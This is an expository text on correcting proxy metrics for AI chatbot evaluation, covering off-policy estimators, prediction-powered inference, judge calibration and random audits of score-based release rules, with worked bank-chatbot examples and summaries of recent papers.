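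A single wrong prediction should change someone's opinion of a benchmark only moderately. Suppose a good benchmark correctly predicts whether an AI system will help in 80% of settings, and a useless one in 50%. A wrong prediction is then 2.5 times as likely from the useless benchmark. Someone who thought the benchmark was equally likely to be good or useless should raise their estimate that it is useless from 50% to 71%. The change should be smaller still if researchers are more likely to publish surprising failures.

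To measure how well a score predicts patients' outcomes, Penda would have to randomly assign clinicians to several models with different scores. If it split the 103 clinicians among five models, each group would have about 1,900 patients and 40 treatment failures, far too few to distinguish one model from another. This kind of study is more realistic for outcomes that are common and quick to measure, such as repeat contact at the bank.

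## Correcting a proxy with logs, small outcome samples and random audits

Measuring how well a score predicts outcomes can take thousands of customers, so most teams can't do it for every change. But they usually have records of how an older system performed, and they can find out what happened in a few hundred cases. Either source can improve on the raw score, provided the team knows how each case got into the data.

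### Estimating a new system from an old one's logs

*Off-policy evaluation* uses outcomes logged under one policy to estimate how another would have performed. Suppose the bank's chatbot can send customers who have lost a card either a link to a help page or step-by-step instructions. It sends the link 80% of the time under the old prompt and would send it 30% of the time under the new one. The log contains 1,000 conversations under the old prompt.

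| Reply | Logged | Resolved | Share under old prompt | Share under new prompt | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link | 800 | 400 | 80% | 30% | 0.375 |
| Instructions | 200 | 140 | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |

The old prompt resolved 54% of these cases. *Importance weighting* gives more weight to replies that the new prompt would send more often. With Y equal to 1 for a resolved case and 0 otherwise:

w = P(reply under new prompt) / P(reply under old prompt)

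weighted estimate = average of w × Y

Here that is (400 × 0.375 + 140 × 3.5) / 1,000, or 64%.

The *direct method* uses a model's prediction, m, of how often each reply resolves the problem:

direct estimate = average over questions of the sum, over replies, of P(reply under new prompt) × m

If the model predicts 55% for the link and 60% for the instructions, the estimate is 0.3 × 55% + 0.7 × 60% = 58.5%. This method needs no weights, but any error in the model carries over to the estimate.

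The *doubly robust estimator* corrects the direct estimate using the model's errors on the logged cases:

doubly robust estimate = direct estimate + average of w × (Y − m)

The model predicted 440 resolutions for the link, 40 too many, and 120 for the instructions, 20 too few. The correction is (−40 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5) / 1,000, or 5.5 points, which raises the estimate to 64%. With enough data, the estimator gives the right answer if either the weights or the predictions are right.

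Uneven weights make an estimate less precise. The *effective sample size*, (sum of w)² / (sum of w²), is about 390 in this example, so the 1,000 conversations give an estimate roughly as precise as 390 conversations under the new prompt would.

### Why weighting breaks down for long text

When a chatbot writes its own replies instead of choosing from a list of two, the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its words, so small differences multiply. Suppose that at each word the chatbot chooses between two options, with equal probability under the old prompt and with probabilities of 60% and 40% under the new one. The average of w² is then 1.04 for one word and 1.04ⁿ for n words, and the effective sample size is about the number of conversations divided by that average. For 1,000 conversations, the effective sample size is about 20 if replies are 100 words long. It is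 less than one if they are 200 words long, because almost all the weight falls on a few replies that the log may not contain.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested weighting on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Logged replies from a Llama model were used to evaluate an identical copy, a larger model, a version with a different prompt and a deliberately unhelpful version. The effective sample size was below 1% of the log for the last three. It was only 26% for the identical copy, even though every weight should have been 1, because the word probabilities had to be recomputed after the replies were written and the recomputed values were unreliable.

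Landesberg and Narayan then smoothed the weights, which raised the effective sample size above 80%. The weighted estimates still ranked only 47% of pairs of systems correctly, about as well as guessing, because smoothing evens out the weights but can't supply replies that the old system rarely wrote. For each new system, Landesberg and Narayan defined a set of typical replies that covers 90% of what the system writes. Only 19% to 49% of the logged replies fell into that set for the three changed systems. They recommend relying on logs only when at least 70% of the logged replies fall into the set, and only the copy met that standard.

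Weighting can still work for choices from a short list, such as which help page a chatbot sends or whether it transfers the customer. The team should record the probability of each choice when the chatbot makes it, since that probability may be impossible to recover later.

### When users choose the model

The calculations so far assume that software picked each reply with known probabilities. In many products, though, the user picks the model, or a *router* (a program that sends each question to one of several models) does. Weighting can't correct for choices that depend on something nobody recorded, which is also a problem in studies of medical treatment.

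Suppose the bank offers a quick assistant and a thorough one that are equally good. Half of 1,000 customers are in a hurry, and 80% of those customers choose the quick assistant, while only 20% of the others do. Customers in a hurry often give up, so only 50% of them get a resolution with either assistant, compared with 80% of the others. The log will show a resolution rate of 56% for the quick assistant and 74% for the thorough one. This 18-point gap comes entirely from which customers chose each assistant, and a longer log would make the bank more confident in the gap without removing the bias.

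Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, combine such a log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models at random and records outcomes. The other is a replay, in which each model answers the same stored questions. Their main theorem says that the experiment and the replay are enough to determine how good each model is:

value of a model on a question = average of r(question, reply) over the replies the model writes in the replay

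Here r is the average outcome in the experiment for a given question and reply. The comparison is valid without the log, but the log can make the estimates more precise. The experiment can be small because a reply from any model helps to estimate r. With 20 models and 200 randomised outcomes, by contrast, a simple comparison of averages would have only ten outcomes per model.

The theorem requires the model to affect the outcome only through the text it writes, so it doesn't account for harm caused by slower replies. The experiment must also include replies like those in the replay. The method covers only single replies, because in a longer conversation the customer's mood affects their next message and therefore what the chatbot writes. This excludes most support conversations.

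Jin and Syrgkanis tested six ways of using the data, working with summaries that 20 models wrote of 48 news articles. An LLM judge had scored every summary, and simulated users with different tastes chose the models in the log. They measured each method by its *regret*, the gap in score between the model it recommends for an article and the best model available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Log entries | Randomised outcomes | Regret, experiment only | Regret, best method using the log |
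|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0120 |

The log seems to help with 20 randomised outcomes but not with 200. This makes sense, but the evidence is thin. The first method doesn't use the log, so its regret with 20 outcomes should be the same in both cases, yet it was 0.0170 in one and 0.0140 in the other. That difference is about as large as the apparent benefit of the log. In addition, the last column shows the best of four methods, picked for each row after seeing the results.

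Across 48 settings, the most reliable method pooled the log with the experiment and used the experiment to set the log's weight. Its regret averaged 4.8% above that of the best method in each setting, compared with 8.8% for the experiment alone and 7.9% for the log alone. Since the confounded log did better alone than the experiment did, confounding can't have done much harm in this benchmark, though it could do far more in a real product. Both the log and the experiment were samples from the same stored summaries, so the benchmark tested the statistics without involving real users.

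The doubly robust correction can also increase error when there are few randomised outcomes. In estimates of each model's average quality, it reduced the log-only method's typical error from 0.048 to 0.039 but nearly doubled the experiment-only method's, from 0.084 to 0.161.

### Correcting the judge's average

If the team can have the new system answer questions itself, it doesn't need to reweight old replies. It can score thousands of new replies cheaply, and only the outcomes are scarce. *Prediction-powered inference* uses a small random sample of outcomes to correct the average score:

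estimate = judge's average on all cases + (average outcome − judge's average) on the labelled cases

Suppose the judge passes 78% of 10,000 conversations from a trial of the new prompt. The bank also phones 400 other customers from the trial, chosen at random, and asks whether their problem was solved. The judge passed 77% of those customers' conversations, but 66% of the customers say yes. The judge's pass rate is therefore 11 points too high, and the corrected estimate is 78 − 11 = 67%.

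Without the correction, the bank would report 78% with a margin of less than one point either way, which is precise and wrong.

The correction is more precise when the judge's errors are consistent, so a judge that reliably passes too many conversations can be more useful than one that errs in both directions. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 60 of the 400 conversations and wrongly failed 16. The standard error of the corrected estimate is then about 2.1 points, compared with 2.4 from the phone calls alone, so using the judge improves precision as much as making about 85 extra calls. If the judge had made only 44 errors, all of them wrong passes, its average bias would be the same, but the standard error would fall to 1.6 points, and using the judge would be equivalent to making about 460 extra calls.

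In *proxymate*, Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) describe checks that Meta runs before using or correcting a proxy. They prove that this correction makes an estimate worse if the proxy was already accurate on average, because it adds noise from the labelled sample. In the bank's example, it would raise the standard error from 0.4 to 2.1 points. But a team can't know that a judge is accurate without collecting outcomes, and a small sample can't rule out an error of a few points.

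The correction also assumes that the labelled cases are representative, and one of Meta's applications shows how badly it can fail when they aren't. A team wanted to know what share of accounts on a messaging platform were scams. Experts had labelled about 42,000 of more than a million accounts, but these came from a review queue full of accounts that someone had already flagged. (Meta altered the published figures to protect confidential data, while preserving their relative sizes.)

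| Estimate | Share of accounts that are scams |
|---|---|
| Expert labels, as collected | 31.9% |
| Proxy, uncorrected | 13.9% |
| Proxy, with prediction-powered correction | 10.7% |
| Expert labels, reweighted to match all accounts | 3.0% |

The correction moved the proxy's estimate toward the reweighted figure of 3.0% but left it more than three times as high, because the correction was based on the proxy's errors on flagged accounts, which differ from its errors on ordinary ones. The 3.0% is also uncertain, since the reweighting relied heavily on a small part of the sample. After reweighting, the three candidate proxies detected only 17% to 32% of scams, and the team rejected all of them.

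Meta rejected every candidate proxy in two of the six applications that Darmon and colleagues describe in detail. One of those rejections kept the company from training an advertising model on biased outcomes. We can't estimate how often proxies fail from six applications chosen for a paper, but the rejections show that checking a proxy before use can change a decision.

One proxy that Meta accepted predicts whether customers will fail to pay, which otherwise takes at least 60 days to find out. It was poor at predicting individual payments but better at predicting the effects of experiments, a property called trial-level surrogacy. Across 27 comparisons from 22 past experiments, its estimated effects had an R² of 0.82 with the measured effects and matched their direction in 23 cases. Meta uses it to decide whether a change helps or hurts, but waits for the real outcome when it needs to know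 by how much.

### Calibrating the judge and testing each new system

Subtracting one average error is a crude correction if the judge is accurate on some replies and far too generous on others. Landesberg and Narayan first convert the judge's scores into predicted outcomes using *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as the score rises. Suppose replies with judge scores of 60, 70, 80 and 90 have average outcomes of 0.50, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.75, with the same number of replies at each score. The average outcome falls between scores of 70 and 80, so the method replaces both values with their average, 0.60, which leaves the overall average unchanged.

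The team learns this curve from labelled replies by one system and then applies it to others. That works only if the curve still holds for the new system. With f(S) as the predicted outcome for a reply with score S, the *residual* is Y − f(S), and the condition for an unbiased estimate is:

average of Y − f(S) under the new system = 0

Economists who use a surrogate index usually have to assume something like this. Landesberg and Narayan recommend testing the assumption by labelling 50 to 200 replies from each new system. If the average residual is clearly different from zero, the team should recalibrate or not report an absolute score for that system.

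The experiment used GPT-4.1 nano as the cheap judge and GPT-5 for the "oracle" labels, which stand in for true quality. With all 4,961 prompts and 5% of cases labelled, the method ranked 99% of pairs of systems correctly, at about a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. Across all sample sizes and shares of labels, it ranked an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. The uncalibrated judge already ranked 91% of pairs correctly, and four of the ten pairs included the deliberately unhelpful system, which should be easy to rank.

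Calibration made a much bigger difference to the absolute scores. In 50 runs, the 95% confidence intervals based on raw judge scores never contained the true value. Calibrating the judge but treating the calibration curve as exact gave intervals that contained it only 15% to 52% of the time. The recommended method refits the curve on many random resamples of the data and adds the average residual from the labelled cases to the estimate, much like prediction-powered inference. Its intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time.

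The residual test also flagged the system designed to make it fail. That system's unhelpful replies had an average residual of −0.31, where scores run from 0 to 1, so the calibrated judge rated them far too highly. The identical copy, the larger model and the version with a different prompt all passed. In a separate test on programming problems, GPT-4o mini overrated its own answers by 0.065.

Real differences between prompts are much smaller in magnitude than −0.31, and a small sample can easily miss them. If the judge's errors vary as much as in the bank's phone survey, 200 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 8 points. Detecting a 2-point bias, the size of the improvement the bank's engineer was looking for, would take about 3,500 labels. A team should therefore report the confidence interval for the average residual as well as whether the system passed. The average can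 also hide errors that cancel out, such as overrating long replies and underrating short ones.

The bigger limitation is that the experiment used GPT-5 as the oracle instead of customer outcomes. GPT-5 is a stronger judge, but the experiment shows only that a cheap model can be calibrated to agree with an expensive one, and the residual test can't detect errors that both models share. The method would work with real outcomes, but they are harder to collect. An expert can grade a reply that was never sent, but the bank can't measure whether a reply helped a customer without sending it, so it would have to run a small live test to label 200 cases for a new prompt.

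### How a release rule hides its own failures

If the bank adopts the ship, test or kill rule, it will no longer measure outcomes for the changes it releases or drops on the score alone. Schultzberg points out that these are the decisions whose risk the rule is meant to control.

If developers learn to write prompts that please the judge, large score gains may stop leading to more resolutions. The remaining A/B tests cover only changes with moderate scores, where the old relation between scores and resolutions may still hold. Schultzberg proves that unaudited data can't rule out any failure rate among released changes, from 0% to 100%. Unlike in the selective labels problem, the team knows exactly how the cases were selected, so it can extrapolate the relation from the tested changes to the released ones, but it can't check whether the relation holds there.

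Schultzberg's remedy is an *audit experiment*, in which the team A/B tests a random share of the changes it would have released on the score alone. The choice has to be random because results from only the changes the team doubts won't represent the others. Audits also help to re-estimate the relation between score and outcome, because changes with extreme scores give more information about the slope of a line than those in the middle.

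In a simulation from the same paper, the team considers 150 changes in each round, and from the seventh round on, score gains beyond two points reduce the outcome. Without audits, the team keeps releasing about 19 changes a round, and about 31% of them fail to help, although the rule was supposed to limit this to 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detects the problem in only 1.7% of runs, while auditing 40% of releases detects it in 96%, typically after three and a half rounds.

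### How long a drift goes unnoticed

A team can estimate in advance how quickly its audits would detect a problem. In Schultzberg's running example, a released change raises the resolution rate by 0.38 points on average. A single audit is a noisy check on this. True effects vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 0.216 points, and the A/B test adds an error of 0.3, so the combined figure is √(0.216² + 0.3²), or 0.37. For a one-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection:

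audits needed = ((1.64 + 0.84) × 0.37 / drop in average effect)²

If the average gain falls by 0.30 points, so that released changes do almost nothing, the team needs about 10 audits. If it falls by 0.15, the team needs about 38. Suppose the bank would release 20 changes a month on the score alone:

| Share audited | Audits a month | Months to detect a drop of 0.30 | Months to detect a drop of 0.15 |
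|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 10 | 38 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.5 | 9.5 |
| 40% | 8 | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 100% | 20 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

At an audit rate of 20%, the bank would release about 50 nearly useless changes before noticing the larger drop. A bank that releases only two changes a month would take 25 months to notice it, and by then it would probably have replaced the model, the judge or both. Such a bank is better off testing every change, and using the score would save it few experiments anyway.

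These times are optimistic because they exclude the weeks each A/B test takes and are based on a single test on data collected after the drift began. In practice, the team doesn't know when a drift will start, so it has to check after every audit and use a stricter threshold to avoid false alarms. The break in Schultzberg's simulation reduced the average gain by roughly 0.3 points, and detecting it took about 27 audits instead of 10.

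### What audits cost customers

Auditing a release exposes fewer customers to an untested change, because the change would otherwise have gone to everyone and the audit keeps some customers on the old version. If the change is good, those customers miss the improvement during the test. In the running example, about 38 more problems would go unsolved for every 10,000 conversations on the old version.

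The bank could reduce this cost by holding back only 5% of customers instead of half. Schultzberg notes that the test can then run alongside the release without delaying it. But the smaller held-back group makes the comparison noisier, so the test would need about five times as many customers in total for the same precision.

Auditing dropped changes is harder to justify because it gives some customers a version that the score predicts will be worse. By the same formulas, these changes lower the resolution rate by about 0.37 points on average. The loss per 10,000 conversations is almost the same as from holding back a good release, but here the bank causes it by acting. Auditing them is also less useful, since wrongly dropping a change only means missing an improvement. A low audit rate for dropped changes seems reasonable, with no audits of changes that failed for a serious reason, such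 as revealing account details. The results would then apply only to the kinds of change the bank was willing to test.

Schultzberg leaves the best audit rate open. It depends on how many changes a team releases, how much damage a bad one does and how quickly the relation between score and outcome is likely to drift. The speed of drift is the hardest of these to know in advance, so it would be sensible to audit heavily after any change to the judge, the model or the way developers use the score, and less once the results have matched the predictions for a while.
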